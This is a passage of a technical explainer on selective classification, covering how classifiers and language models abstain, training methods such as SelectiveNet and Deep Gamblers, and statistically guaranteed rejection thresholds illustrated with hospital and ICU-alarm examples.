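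The first measure, DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring"), is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, and recall is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The second measure, DS-AURC, takes the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each coverage of the familiar inputs and averages these risks over all coverages.

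Suppose we add 100 outliers to the 1,000 cases in the running example, and 60 of these outliers have a confidence of at least 0.80. A familiarity threshold rejects 80 of the outliers, including 50 of those 60, but it also rejects 5% of the familiar cases in every band.

| Thresholds used | Correct accepted | Errors accepted | Outliers accepted | Selective risk | F1 | Total cost at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
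| None | 886 | 114 | 100 | 19.5% | 0.844 | 214 |
| Confidence of 0.80 | 679 | 21 | 60 | 10.7% | 0.772 | 149 |
| Familiarity | 842 | 108 | 20 | 13.2% | 0.855 | 154 |
| Both | 645 | 20 | 10 | 4.4% | 0.770 | 115 |

Using both thresholds gives the lowest total cost, but also the lowest F1. Maximizing F1 means accepting any group of cases in which the share of correct answers exceeds half of the highest F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is at most 0.5, which implies a rejection cost of at least 0.5. DS-F1 is therefore a poor guide for a hospital whose rejection cost c is 0.2. DS-AURC avoids this problem because it is not based on a single operating point, but it averages over coverages that the hospital would never use.

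In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a second score helped mainly with outliers very different from the training data. For a CIFAR-100 network, these included printed textures and handwritten digits. The largest class probability alone had an AURC of 0.368 on this mixture. A score called Gram, which measures unusual patterns in the network's internal features, did much worse alone, at 0.549. But combining the two lowered the AURC to 0.313, so a score that performs poorly alone can still help reject outliers. With outliers that resembled the training photographs, the best combination lowered the AURC only slightly, from 0.203 for the largest class probability alone to 0.196.

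These results are optimistic because both measures use thresholds chosen on the test data. A second threshold chosen this way can never make the result worse, since it can be set low enough to have no effect. Li and colleagues also tried choosing the thresholds beforehand, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and then testing with handwritten digits. Two thresholds gave an F1 of 0.260, compared with 0.249 for the better single threshold. The best pair for the digits would have given 0.319, so choosing thresholds on a different kind of outlier lowered F1 by more than five times as much as adding a second threshold raised it.

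## Training the rejector or adding it afterwards

Most of the confidence scores compared so far come from classifiers trained to answer every input. Another approach is to train the classifier and the rejector together. Geifman and El-Yaniv motivate this with an exam of ten questions, one per topic, of which students must answer five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics while Bob studies all ten, so Alice should get the higher grade. Similarly, a network that has to answer only 70% of inputs might do better on those if its training ignores the rest.

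### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Ideally, training would minimise the real cost, which is 1 for each accepted error and c for each abstention. But neural networks learn through many small changes to their weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change usually alters no label and moves no case across the threshold, so the invented classifier's total cost would stay at 81 and training would have no direction to follow.

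Training instead uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the decisions with the lowest real loss, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, already has this property when combined with a threshold. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class, and its average is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities of the classes. Applying Chow's rule to these probabilities then gives the best decisions. A learned rejector can therefore beat a threshold only because data and models are limited in practice, and consistency provides no guarantee under those conditions.

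### SelectiveNet's selection head

SelectiveNet has a shared network with three output layers, called heads. The prediction head gives the class probabilities. The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, which should be high for cases worth accepting. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. The loss for the first two heads is

average(g × loss) / average(g) + λ × max(0, target coverage − average(g))².

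The first term is the average loss on accepted cases, with each case weighted by g. The second penalises coverage below the target. Suppose four training cases have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%. Accepting all four makes the first term 0.70, and rejecting the hardest lowers it to about 0.27. Rejecting the two hardest lowers it to 0.15, but coverage falls to 50%, and with λ at 32, the value in the paper, the penalty is 2.0.

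The full loss gives equal weight to this selective loss and to the auxiliary head's ordinary loss on all cases. Without the auxiliary head, the network would concentrate on part of the training set before learning useful basic features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong part.

On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its largest class probability. That is about 69 errors instead of 84 among 8,000 accepted images. On photographs of cats and dogs, the error rates at the same coverage were 0.35% for SelectiveNet and 0.68% for the ordinary network.

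Another of Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments weakens the exam argument. They trained a network for 90% coverage, then raised its threshold until it answered 80% of images. Its error rate was 0.79%, no worse than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. Training for the wrong coverage seemed to hurt when the gap was larger. At 70% coverage, the same network's error rate was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for one trained for 70%. The 0.51% varied considerably between runs, however.

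### An extra class for abstaining

Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" class to the network's outputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat each prediction as a bet on a horse race. The network divides its money between the classes and a reserve. Money on the true class pays out o times the stake, money on other classes is lost, and the reserve keeps its value. The loss for each example is

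−ln(o × p_true + p_abstain),

where p_true is the share placed on the true class and p_abstain is the reserve. The payoff o has to lie between 1 and the number of classes. Below 1 it is always best to bet nothing, and above the number of classes it is always best to keep no reserve.

With two classes and a payoff of 1.5, the best reserve for a case whose more likely class has probability p is 1 if p is below 2/3, and 3 × (1 − p) otherwise. That gives 0.6 at p = 0.8 and 0.3 at p = 0.9. Since the reserve falls as p rises above 2/3, a threshold on it rejects the same cases as a threshold on p. If the network learned this loss perfectly, the extra class would add nothing to the ranking of cases. Liu and colleagues point out that the best reserve can be calculated from the class probabilities. They argue that the method's main benefit is a better internal representation of the inputs, rather than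 the learned rejection score.

The payoff is the same for every example throughout training. Self-adaptive training, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead adjusts to how difficult each example proves to be. As *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* describes it, training starts with the ordinary labels. After a set number of passes through the data, it repeatedly replaces each example's target with a weighted average of the old target and the network's current prediction. The loss has two parts:

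cross-entropy against the current target − (1 − t) × ln(p_abstain),

where t is the current target for the labelled class. Suppose each update keeps 90% of the old target, and the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of only 0.2. Then t falls from 1 to 0.92 after one update and to about 0.48 after ten, so the weight on abstaining rises from 0 to 0.52. For an example that the network finds easy, t stays close to 1 and the abstain class has almost no weight.

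### Ignoring the trained rejector

In 2023, Feng and colleagues proposed training a network with one of these losses, then ignoring its selection head or abstain class and abstaining when its largest class probability falls below a threshold. They found that this worked better than the trained rejector, and concluded that the earlier gains came from a better classifier.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, and Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs. The table gives the error rates at 50% coverage. The two columns in each pair use the same training method and differ only in the score.

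| Dataset | SelectiveNet: selection head | SelectiveNet: largest probability | Deep Gamblers: abstain class | Deep Gamblers: largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 6.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 15.5% | 15.4% | 21.8% | 14.4% |

On ImageNet-100, Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 20.8% at full coverage, and rejecting half the images with its abstain class barely lowered it. SelectiveNet's selection head did better, and at 70% coverage its error rate was about the same as when images were rejected by their largest class probability (8.3% against 8.5%).

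Mishra and colleagues suggest that the selection head can fail because its training includes few of the errors it is supposed to predict. It learns which cases are hard from the network's losses on the training data, but large networks can get almost all of that data right.

With no inputs rejected, the classifiers trained with SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. On ImageNet-100, the error rate was 21.8% for the ordinary network, 21.1% for SelectiveNet and 20.8% for Deep Gamblers. On CIFAR-100, both methods reduced it from 22.3% to 21.7%.

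A larger comparison found no overall advantage in training networks to abstain. In 2024, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, at coverages from 70% to 99%. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks, scored by their average largest probability, always ranked first. A single ordinary network with the same kind of score had the second-lowest average error, ahead of every network trained to abstain. Most differences were too small to be statistically significant, and the leading group contained 8 to 14 methods at each coverage. The benchmark used only one network architecture and one training-test split per dataset, so it may have missed settings that suit a particular method.

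It also found that most methods reject too many cases from the rarer class. On seven binary datasets in which at most a quarter of cases belonged to that class, SelectiveNet at 70% coverage made the class's share of accepted cases 0.375 times its share of all cases. If 20% of loan applicants default, for example, defaulters would make up 7.5% of the applicants the model classifies. Only the two methods that choose rejections to protect the ranking of positives above negatives avoided this.

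### The SYNC loss

The SYNC loss tries to repair the selection head. Mishra and colleagues add a term to SelectiveNet's loss,

μ × (g − (largest class probability)^γ)²,

which penalises disagreement between the selection head and the classifier's own confidence. The weight μ sets the strength of the penalty, and the exponent γ adjusts the confidence that g should match.

On ImageNet-100 at 50% coverage, the selection head trained with SYNC had an error rate of 3.3%, lower than SelectiveNet with either score. Using the same SYNC network's largest probability gave 5.6%, so here the trained rejector ranked cases better than the classifier's own probabilities. But on CIFAR-100, the largest probability was slightly better (3.5% against 4.0%). On Stanford Cars the two were about equal, at 15.2% and 15.3%, and Deep Gamblers with the largest probability did better than both.

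The results also depend heavily on γ. On CIFAR-100 at 60% coverage, the selection head's error rate was about 6% with γ at 0.5 but 12.8% with γ at 2.5. At 80% coverage, a γ of 1 was best. At full coverage, SYNC reduced the error rate on ImageNet-100 from an ordinary network's 21.8% to 20.2%. Mishra and colleagues don't compare the two at lower coverages, so it is unclear how much SYNC improves on a plain threshold.

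### Language models trained to abstain

In October 2026, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* included this control for language models. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Its main example of abstention training was TruthRL, the method with a fixed penalty of 1 for each error. For each trained model, the researchers set a threshold on the original model's confidence so that both models answered the same share of questions.

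At equal coverage, training can reduce selective risk by improving the answers or by improving the choice of which answers to withhold. The study separates the two with the formula

selective risk = original error rate / coverage − answering gain − (rejection rate / coverage) × rejection precision.

The answering gain is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. Rejection precision is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. For the invented classifier with bands A and B accepted, the answering gain is zero and rejection precision is 93/300, or 0.31. The formula gives a selective risk of 0.163 − 0 − 0.133 = 0.030, matching the 3.0% found earlier. If retraining corrected a net 7 errors among the 700 accepted cases, the answering gain would be 0.01 and the risk would fall to 2.0%.

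TruthRL had an average rejection precision of 84.3%, about the same as the 84.6% reached by a threshold on semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling ten more answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups. A threshold on the original model's average log-probability for its answer reached only 59.5%, so comparing TruthRL with that threshold alone would overstate how much abstention training improves decisions about when to abstain. TruthRL's advantage over the semantic entropy threshold came from its answering gain, which averaged 5.1 percentage points.

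The arithmetic of the split is exact, but a TruthRL abstention counts as a good rejection whenever the original model's answer was wrong, even if training would have enabled TruthRL to answer correctly. The two precision figures therefore do not quite measure the same skill.

The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. They trained the original models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and then added a threshold on a confidence score. The score came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The table gives the average selective risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model.

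| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Original model with probe | Trained for accuracy, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training accounts for the whole improvement from 31.5% to 26.0% in the TruthRL row. The thresholded system's narrow win over TruthRL is less secure, since it had lower risk in only 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Its average advantage was 5.1 points on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but it was 0.3 points worse on the other two models. A threshold controlled coverage much better, since changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

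This result agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that training to abstain helps mostly by improving the answers. It goes further because Feng and colleagues still trained the classifier with a special loss and discarded only its rejector, whereas the language models did about as well without any training to abstain.

### Where a learned rejector helps

The probe is a learned rejector, trained on a finished model. The model's internal activations can contain information about errors that its output probabilities do not. Accuracy training often weakened the models' other confidence scores, especially for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a newly trained probe still worked well. The probe also takes far less computation per question than sampling ten extra answers.

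A learned rejector is most promising when it receives information that the classifier does not. Suppose a hospital records which scanner produced each image, but the classifier is given only the image. Of the 150 cases in band C, 50 come from an old scanner and include 25 errors, while the other 100 include only 8. With c at 0.2, a plain threshold rejects all 150. A rejector that uses the scanner's age could reject the 50 and accept the 100, reducing the total cost from 81 to 69.

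A more flexible rejector can also help when the classifier is weak. If the classifier draws a straight boundary where the true one is curved, it may be confidently wrong throughout a region far from its own boundary, and the rejector can learn to reject that region. Retraining the classifier would usually be better, but this is impossible if a supplier provides it as a finished product, perhaps without class probabilities.

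A separate rejector often does worse than a threshold when it has no extra information and no clear weakness to correct, as it did in Kuboyama's experiments with tabular data. The 2024 benchmark included two such methods, REG, which predicts the classifier's loss on each case, and SELE, which learns to rank cases by loss. Both were among the worst methods on problems with more than two classes. They train the classifier on only half the training data and use the rest for the rejector, so a weaker classifier may explain part of the result.

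Learned rejectors can also use losses that include the accuracy of the person who receives the rejected cases.

### Choosing a method and testing it

A team that can train its own classifier should first try a plain threshold on an accurate ordinary classifier or an ensemble, and try joint training only if that cannot reach the required error rate. SelectiveNet, a joint training method, may also need a separate network for each target coverage.

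The test of joint training needs three systems at the same coverage. The numbers here are invented.

| System | Errors among 700 accepted cases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, threshold on largest probability | 21 |
| Jointly trained classifier, threshold on largest probability | 15 |
| Jointly trained classifier, trained rejector | 17 |

If the team compared only the first and last systems, it would wrongly credit the trained rejector with avoiding four errors. The middle system is the control because it combines the last system's classifier with a plain threshold. Comparing all three shows that the new loss produced a better classifier and that the trained rejector made the result slightly worse. The team should keep the new classifier and use the plain threshold instead of the trained rejector.

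The ordinary classifier should have the same architecture, training data and amount of tuning as the jointly trained one. The team should also train each network from several random starts, since a difference of two errors could easily be due to chance.

If the classifier is fixed, the test only has to compare the trained rejector with a plain threshold on the same classifier. The rejector should learn from labelled cases that the classifier has not seen, because a classifier makes too few errors on its own training data. If the team could retrain the classifier, it should also test a plain threshold on a version trained with those extra cases added.

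## Fixing the threshold with a statistical guarantee

Even a well-trained classifier with a good confidence score needs a rejection threshold. Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% errors among accepted predictions. If it takes labelled cases held back from training and chooses the lowest threshold at which the error rate among accepted cases is 5% or less, the error rate on new cases will often exceed 5%.

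### Why the observed error rate is too optimistic

An error rate measured on a sample is only an estimate, and searching for the best threshold biases it downwards, because the search tends to select thresholds that happened to have few errors in that sample. Suppose one threshold accepts 780 of the 1,000 cases and has a true selective risk of 5.5%. We would expect about 43 errors, but about 30% of the time there will be 39 or fewer, and the threshold will seem to meet the target. Each additional threshold the hospital tries is another chance for an unsafe one to pass. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026), which uses a classifier to identify molecules from mass spectra, warns against matching a target on held-out data for this reason.

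Adding a margin of error at each threshold helps, but a search over many thresholds can still select one that misses the target error rate. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification*, tested models that check claims about which of two objects in a picture is on the left. They tried every distinct confidence score as a threshold and used a 90% upper bound on the error rate at each. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the error rate on test data met the 10% target in only 76% to 86% of random splits. Some of the misses may be due to chance variation in the test data, and the paper claims no guarantee.

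### The procedure

Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee requires a calibration set, which is labelled data not used in training. Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe the standard procedure for language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, and the same procedure works for any classifier.

1. Freeze the classifier, the confidence score and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
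2. For each candidate, count the accepted calibration cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk at each candidate.
4. Make each bound stricter to allow for the number of candidates.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest coverage whose bound is no higher than the target. If none passes, the data cannot support the target.

The usual bound is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the value U that solves

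Σ C(n, j) × Uʲ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is U. With δ at 0.05, any error rate above U would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. So for a single threshold fixed in advance, the true selective risk is below U with at least 95% confidence.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for several candidates, divides δ by the number of candidates. With five candidates and a δ of 0.05, each bound uses 0.01. Each bound has at most a 1% chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the five is too low is at most 5%. If none is too low, every candidate that passes is safe, and the hospital can choose any of them.

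Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this correction, but the algorithm printed in their paper does not. The printed algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold, so code that follows it lacks the guarantee.

### The 1,000 cases with a 5% target

Suppose the 1,000 cases in the running example are a calibration set and the hospital fixed the five thresholds beforehand. The table gives the bound at each threshold.

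| Bands accepted | Errors / accepted | Observed risk | 95% bound | Bound corrected for five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 500 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| A and B | 21 / 700 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| A to C | 54 / 850 | 6.4% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| A to D | 90 / 950 | 9.5% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| A to E | 114 / 1,000 | 11.4% | 13.2% | 13.9% |

Accepting bands A and B passes the test, since 4.9% is below 5%. Adding band C fails even on the observed error rate. The hospital therefore sets the threshold at 0.80, and the classifier answers 70% of cases.

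It passes only narrowly. With 22 errors instead of 21, the corrected bound would be just over 5%, and the hospital would have to fall back on band A, which has 50% coverage. Even if the true selective risk is 3.0%, well below the 5% target, a fresh calibration set would have 22 or more errors among 700 accepted cases, and so fail the test, about 44% of the time.

Trying more thresholds raises the corrected bound. With 50 candidates, the bound for bands A and B is about 5.6%, which is above the target. Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed risk. It gives 8.7% for bands A and B with five candidates, so the exact Clopper-Pearson bound is well worth the small extra effort.

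With a tenth of the data, no threshold passes. Bands A and B would contain about 70 cases and 2 errors, with a corrected bound of 11.5%. Band A would contain about 50 cases, and even with no errors its bound would be 8.8%. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, gives the smallest number of accepted cases that can meet a target r when none of them is an error:

ln(number of candidates / δ) / −ln(1 − r), rounded up.

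For a 5% target and five candidates, this is 90. The hospital can calculate this number before paying anyone to label cases. In practice the hospital will need more than 90, because a real classifier will make some errors.

A target of 10% lowers the minimum to 44 cases, so band A would pass if it had no errors among its 50 cases. With one error, its bound would be 12.6% and it would fail, so the result would depend largely on luck.

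### Making the search less expensive

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method, mentioned in the first section, reduces the correction by testing fewer thresholds. It sorts the calibration cases by confidence and computes the bound with the threshold set at the middle case's confidence. If the bound meets the target, the method tries a lower threshold. Otherwise it tries a higher one, and each step halves the remaining range. With 5,000 cases, this takes 13 steps, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by 13 instead of 5,000.

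The proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the data determine which one the search tries next. This is harmless if the true selective risk falls steadily as the threshold rises, because the data then don't affect which unsafe thresholds the search can reach before its first mistake. If the risk rises and falls, dividing by 13 may not be enough.

All six bounds published for the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment are also too low for the stated 99.9% confidence. With a target of 1%, the calibration half of the data had about 31 errors among roughly 3,900 accepted images. The paper's formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for these counts, but the published bound is 0.99%. The error rates on the test half were all below their targets, but the thresholds did not have the safety margin the paper describes.

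In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) choose the threshold with a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that the selective risk exceeds the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the risk were exactly at the target. For bands A and B, the probability of 21 or fewer errors in 700 cases at an error rate of 5% is about 0.0065. This is below the 0.01 allowed for each of the five candidates, so the threshold passes. With the Bonferroni correction, this test always gives the same answer as comparing the Clopper-Pearson bound with the target.

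This approach lets the hospital use statisticians' existing, less wasteful methods for running many tests. In fixed-sequence testing, the hospital orders the candidate thresholds beforehand, tests each at the full δ of 0.05, and stops at the first failure. No correction is necessary, because the procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one in the sequence. In the running example, band A passes with a bound of 2.1%, bands A and B together pass with 4.3%, and bands A, B and C together fail. The result is the same as before, but bands A and B would now pass with up to 25 errors instead of 21.

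*Learn then Test* also covers systems with several thresholds, such as one for familiarity and one for confidence. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a system that answers with a set of labels. They limited both the share of familiar images that the system rejected as outliers and the share of the remaining images for which its answer missed the true label. They set δ, the permitted probability of breaking the limits, at 10%. The chosen thresholds broke the limits in about 10% of random splits, so the procedure was hardly more cautious than the guarantee required.

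Using two sets of labelled data also avoids the correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that chooses a threshold on a development set and then checks only that threshold on the calibration set. If the hospital had chosen 0.80 on other data, the bound of 4.3% would apply without correction. But the development set uses labelled cases that could otherwise have made the calibration set larger.

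### When the calibration set is small

Balaji tested these methods on deciding which of a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems to accept, using seven models with between 67 and 158 calibration problems each. In the main comparison, Balaji used three confidence scores per model and set δ at 10%. When the target was three-quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, the standard method with a Bonferroni correction approved a threshold in at most 10% of calibration samples for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score.

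When approvals are this rare, the guarantee gives little assurance that an approved threshold is safe. It allows a 10% chance of failure across all calibration samples, including those where the method approves nothing and so cannot fail. If the method approves a threshold in only 10% of samples, every approved threshold could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. In general, the chance that an approved threshold is unsafe can be as high as δ divided by the chance of approval.

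In one setting of Balaji's simulation, the method approved a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the target, typically by 4% to 12% of its value. In settings where the method approved thresholds often, they were seldom unsafe. A team should therefore estimate how often its procedure would approve a threshold, which it can do by simulation before labelling the calibration set.

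Fixed-sequence testing helps with small samples only if it starts at a threshold that accepts enough cases. The strictest threshold may accept so few that it fails even with no errors, which ends the search. Balaji's version skips such thresholds and starts at one that should accept enough. Across the 21 combinations, it raised average coverage from 5% to 16% and the share of samples with an approved threshold from 10% to 28%. Coverage is still low, and every testing order still requires a minimum number of accepted cases.

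### How conformal prediction differs

Conformal prediction is a popular method that also uses a calibration set, and its guarantee is easily confused with the one described here. It gives each case a set of labels instead of one. A common version scores each calibration case by how poorly its true label fits, such as one minus the classifier's probability for that label, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new case, it includes every label whose score is below the cut-off. The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, on average.

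A classifier that answers only when its prediction set contains exactly one label may be less than 90% accurate on those answers, even if 90% of all its sets contain the true label. Suppose a binary classifier gives both labels for 400 of 1,000 cases and one label for the other 600. The sets with both labels always contain the true label, so any errors must be among the other 600. If there are 100 errors, 90% of all the sets contain the true label, but 16.7% of the single-label answers are wrong.

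*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives the error rate for single-label sets, which depends on how often the method produces empty and single-label sets. These frequencies aren't known in advance. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that several publications use single-label sets to raise accuracy, and recommends selective classification instead.

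Standard conformal methods do not apply directly here because selective risk (the error rate among accepted predictions) can rise or fall as the threshold increases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore uses upper bounds on this risk at a range of thresholds, as in the procedure above. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extended a relative of conformal prediction to selective risk.

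### Intensive-care alarms

The most detailed recent test of these procedures is *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026), which used 5,037 hospital monitor alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Experts had judged 71% of them false. The system can suppress an alarm, keep it, or defer it for review. The error to control is suppressing a genuine alarm, so the selective risk is the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine.

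Syed and Yasaei compared several ways of choosing the threshold for a 5% target at 95% confidence. They did 15 runs, three random starts on each of five data splits, with 59 candidate thresholds.

| Method | Runs with an approved threshold | Of those, runs within 5% on new data | False alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 82.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound, no correction | 14 of 15 | 11 of 14 | 71.7% |
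| Clopper-Pearson bound, corrected | 14 of 15 | 14 of 14 | 57.3% |

Setting the threshold from the observed error rate failed in two-thirds of the 15 runs. Using the corrected bound never failed, but the system then suppressed far fewer false alarms. Conformal prediction limits a different quantity, the share of genuine alarms that the system suppresses. It kept that share within 5% in every run, but met a 2% target in only 8. Because the runs share data, they are weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments would be.

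Adding a second threshold made it harder to get a rule approved. Syed and Yasaei trained a score for signal quality and combined 15 thresholds on it with the original 59, giving 885 candidates. In a stricter test, they chose a rule on one part of the calibration data and checked it on another. With all 885 candidates, a rule was approved in only 1 of 15 runs. A list of 30 thresholds on the original score succeeded in 7 runs, but a list of 3 succeeded in only 1 because it was too coarse to contain a good threshold. When they also used the first part of the data to choose the list, 8 runs succeeded. They devised this method after seeing the long list do badly, so it needs testing on other data.

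They had 1,555 calibration alarms, and estimate that approving a rule in every run at the 5% target would take about 4,000 with 885 candidates or about 2,000 with 59. A team with few labels should therefore keep its list of candidates short and leave out any second score that has not already proved useful.

The target also needs to be chosen carefully. With the 885 candidates and a 5% target, the system suppressed 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%), counted across all runs. With a 10% target, it suppressed 690 (16%), because it also suppressed many more alarms in total. A clinician may care more about the share of genuine alarms that are suppressed than about the selective risk.

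### Repeated records from one patient

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the calibration cases are independent, but the 5,037 alarms came from only 2,260 recordings. Alarms in the same recording share a patient, a monitor and the conditions at the time, so if the system misclassifies one, it is more likely to misclassify the others.

The bound is then calculated as if the data were more informative than they are. As an extreme example, suppose the 700 accepted cases in bands A and B were 350 cases, each recorded twice. The correct calculation might use 10 errors in 350 cases. That gives a corrected bound of about 5.7%, so the threshold would fail.

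Syed and Yasaei kept all alarms from a recording in the same part of the data, which prevents leakage between training and testing but does not make alarms within a part independent. They therefore also recalculated the risk on 2,000 bootstrap samples of whole recordings, which changed none of their decisions to approve a rule. They call this a sensitivity check rather than a second guarantee, partly because 2,000 samples are far too few to estimate the tiny probabilities that a correction for 885 candidates requires. The data also lack patient identifiers, so two recordings may come from the same person.

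A hospital with its own records can avoid the problem by drawing one case at random from each patient for the calibration set. Balaji similarly used one solution per mathematics problem. The calibration set is smaller, but the bound is valid for a population in which each patient counts once. The error rate over all cases may differ if some patients have many more cases than others.

### What the guarantee covers

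For the hospital, the guarantee means that the procedure will choose a threshold with a true selective risk above 5% for at most 5% of calibration sets. The true selective risk is a long-run rate over a population of cases. The guarantee holds only while new cases come from the same population as the calibration set and the classifier stays the same, so a new scanner or a retrained model requires a new calibration set.

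The guarantee does not apply to each individual case or batch. Accepted predictions in band B are still wrong about 8% of the time. Even with a true selective risk of 3%, about 8% of batches of 100 accepted cases will contain more than five errors.

A threshold can also keep the error rate within its target for the majority but not for a minority, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns. This happened with the intensive-care alarms. When the monitor had no usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 suppressed alarms (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were present. The overall rate stayed within the 5% target because alarms without a pulse signal made up only 6% of the total.

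A separate guarantee for each group would require enough labelled cases in each and a correction for more candidates. For a small group, the hospital may do better to abstain on every case. Syed and Yasaei note that refusing to suppress alarms that lack a pulse signal would sacrifice little, since there are so few.

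## Using rejections to choose and improve a model

Developers can use a classifier's rejections to choose between models and to decide whether to collect more data, improve the labels or use a larger network. Barandas and colleagues tested this on artificial data and smartphone recordings. Rabanser and Papernot start with a list of reasons why a classifier that abstains does worse than it would if it ranked all its correct predictions above its incorrect ones.

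### Models with similar accuracy

Barandas and colleagues generated 150,000 points with ten features each, in six equally common classes. They trained nine kinds of classifier on 7,692 of these points, with 20 bootstrap copies of each. A classifier rejected a point if its class probabilities were too evenly spread or if any copy gave a different label. They left the density score out of their three-threshold rule because the data contained no outliers.

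Three of the classifiers had an accuracy of about 84%. All three estimate how common the feature values are in each class, then use Bayes' rule to calculate class probabilities. Gaussian naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each feature and treats the features as independent within a class. Exponential naive Bayes does the same with exponential curves. KDE Bayes uses kernel density estimation, which builds the distribution from the data points without assuming a particular shape.

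The table includes a fourth classifier, KDE naive Bayes, which combines kernel density estimation with the independence assumption. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without rejection | Rejected | Accuracy on the rest | Errors accepted per 1,000 cases | Total cost at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 83.8% | 5.6% | 86.1% | 131 | 142 |
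| Exponential naive Bayes | 84.8% | 10.9% | 89.4% | 94 | 116 |
| KDE Bayes | 84.5% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 71 | 106 |
| KDE naive Bayes | 91.8% | 5.0% | 92.9% | 67 | 77 |

Barandas and colleagues conclude that Gaussian naive Bayes would probably be the best of the three, because it has the lowest uncertainty and about the same accuracy as the others. They add that the analysis changes if the team can reject cases or collect more data.

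The conclusion is wrong for a team that can reject cases. Gaussian naive Bayes rejects the fewest cases of the three classifiers but makes the most errors on the cases it accepts, and at c = 0.2 it has the highest total cost. It has the lowest total cost only if c is above about 0.69. At those values, its 56 rejections add more to the total cost than the 31 errors they avoid would, so answering every case would be better. A low rejection rate has no direct value to a team that cannot reject cases.

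The three models also reject different shares of the cases, so their accuracies on the rest are not comparable. KDE Bayes rejects 178 cases in 1,000, including about 84 that it would have misclassified. If it rejected only 56 of those 178, chosen at random, its accuracy on the other 944 would be about 86.4%, slightly above the 86.1% for Gaussian naive Bayes at the same rejection rate. Rejecting the 56 least certain cases instead should raise its accuracy further. A team that does not know its rejection cost can compare models by AUGRC, the measure from Traub and colleagues that covers every rejection rate.

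KDE naive Bayes is better than all three at every rejection cost. Barandas and colleagues left it out because they wanted to compare models of similar accuracy, but a team choosing a model would have no reason to exclude it.

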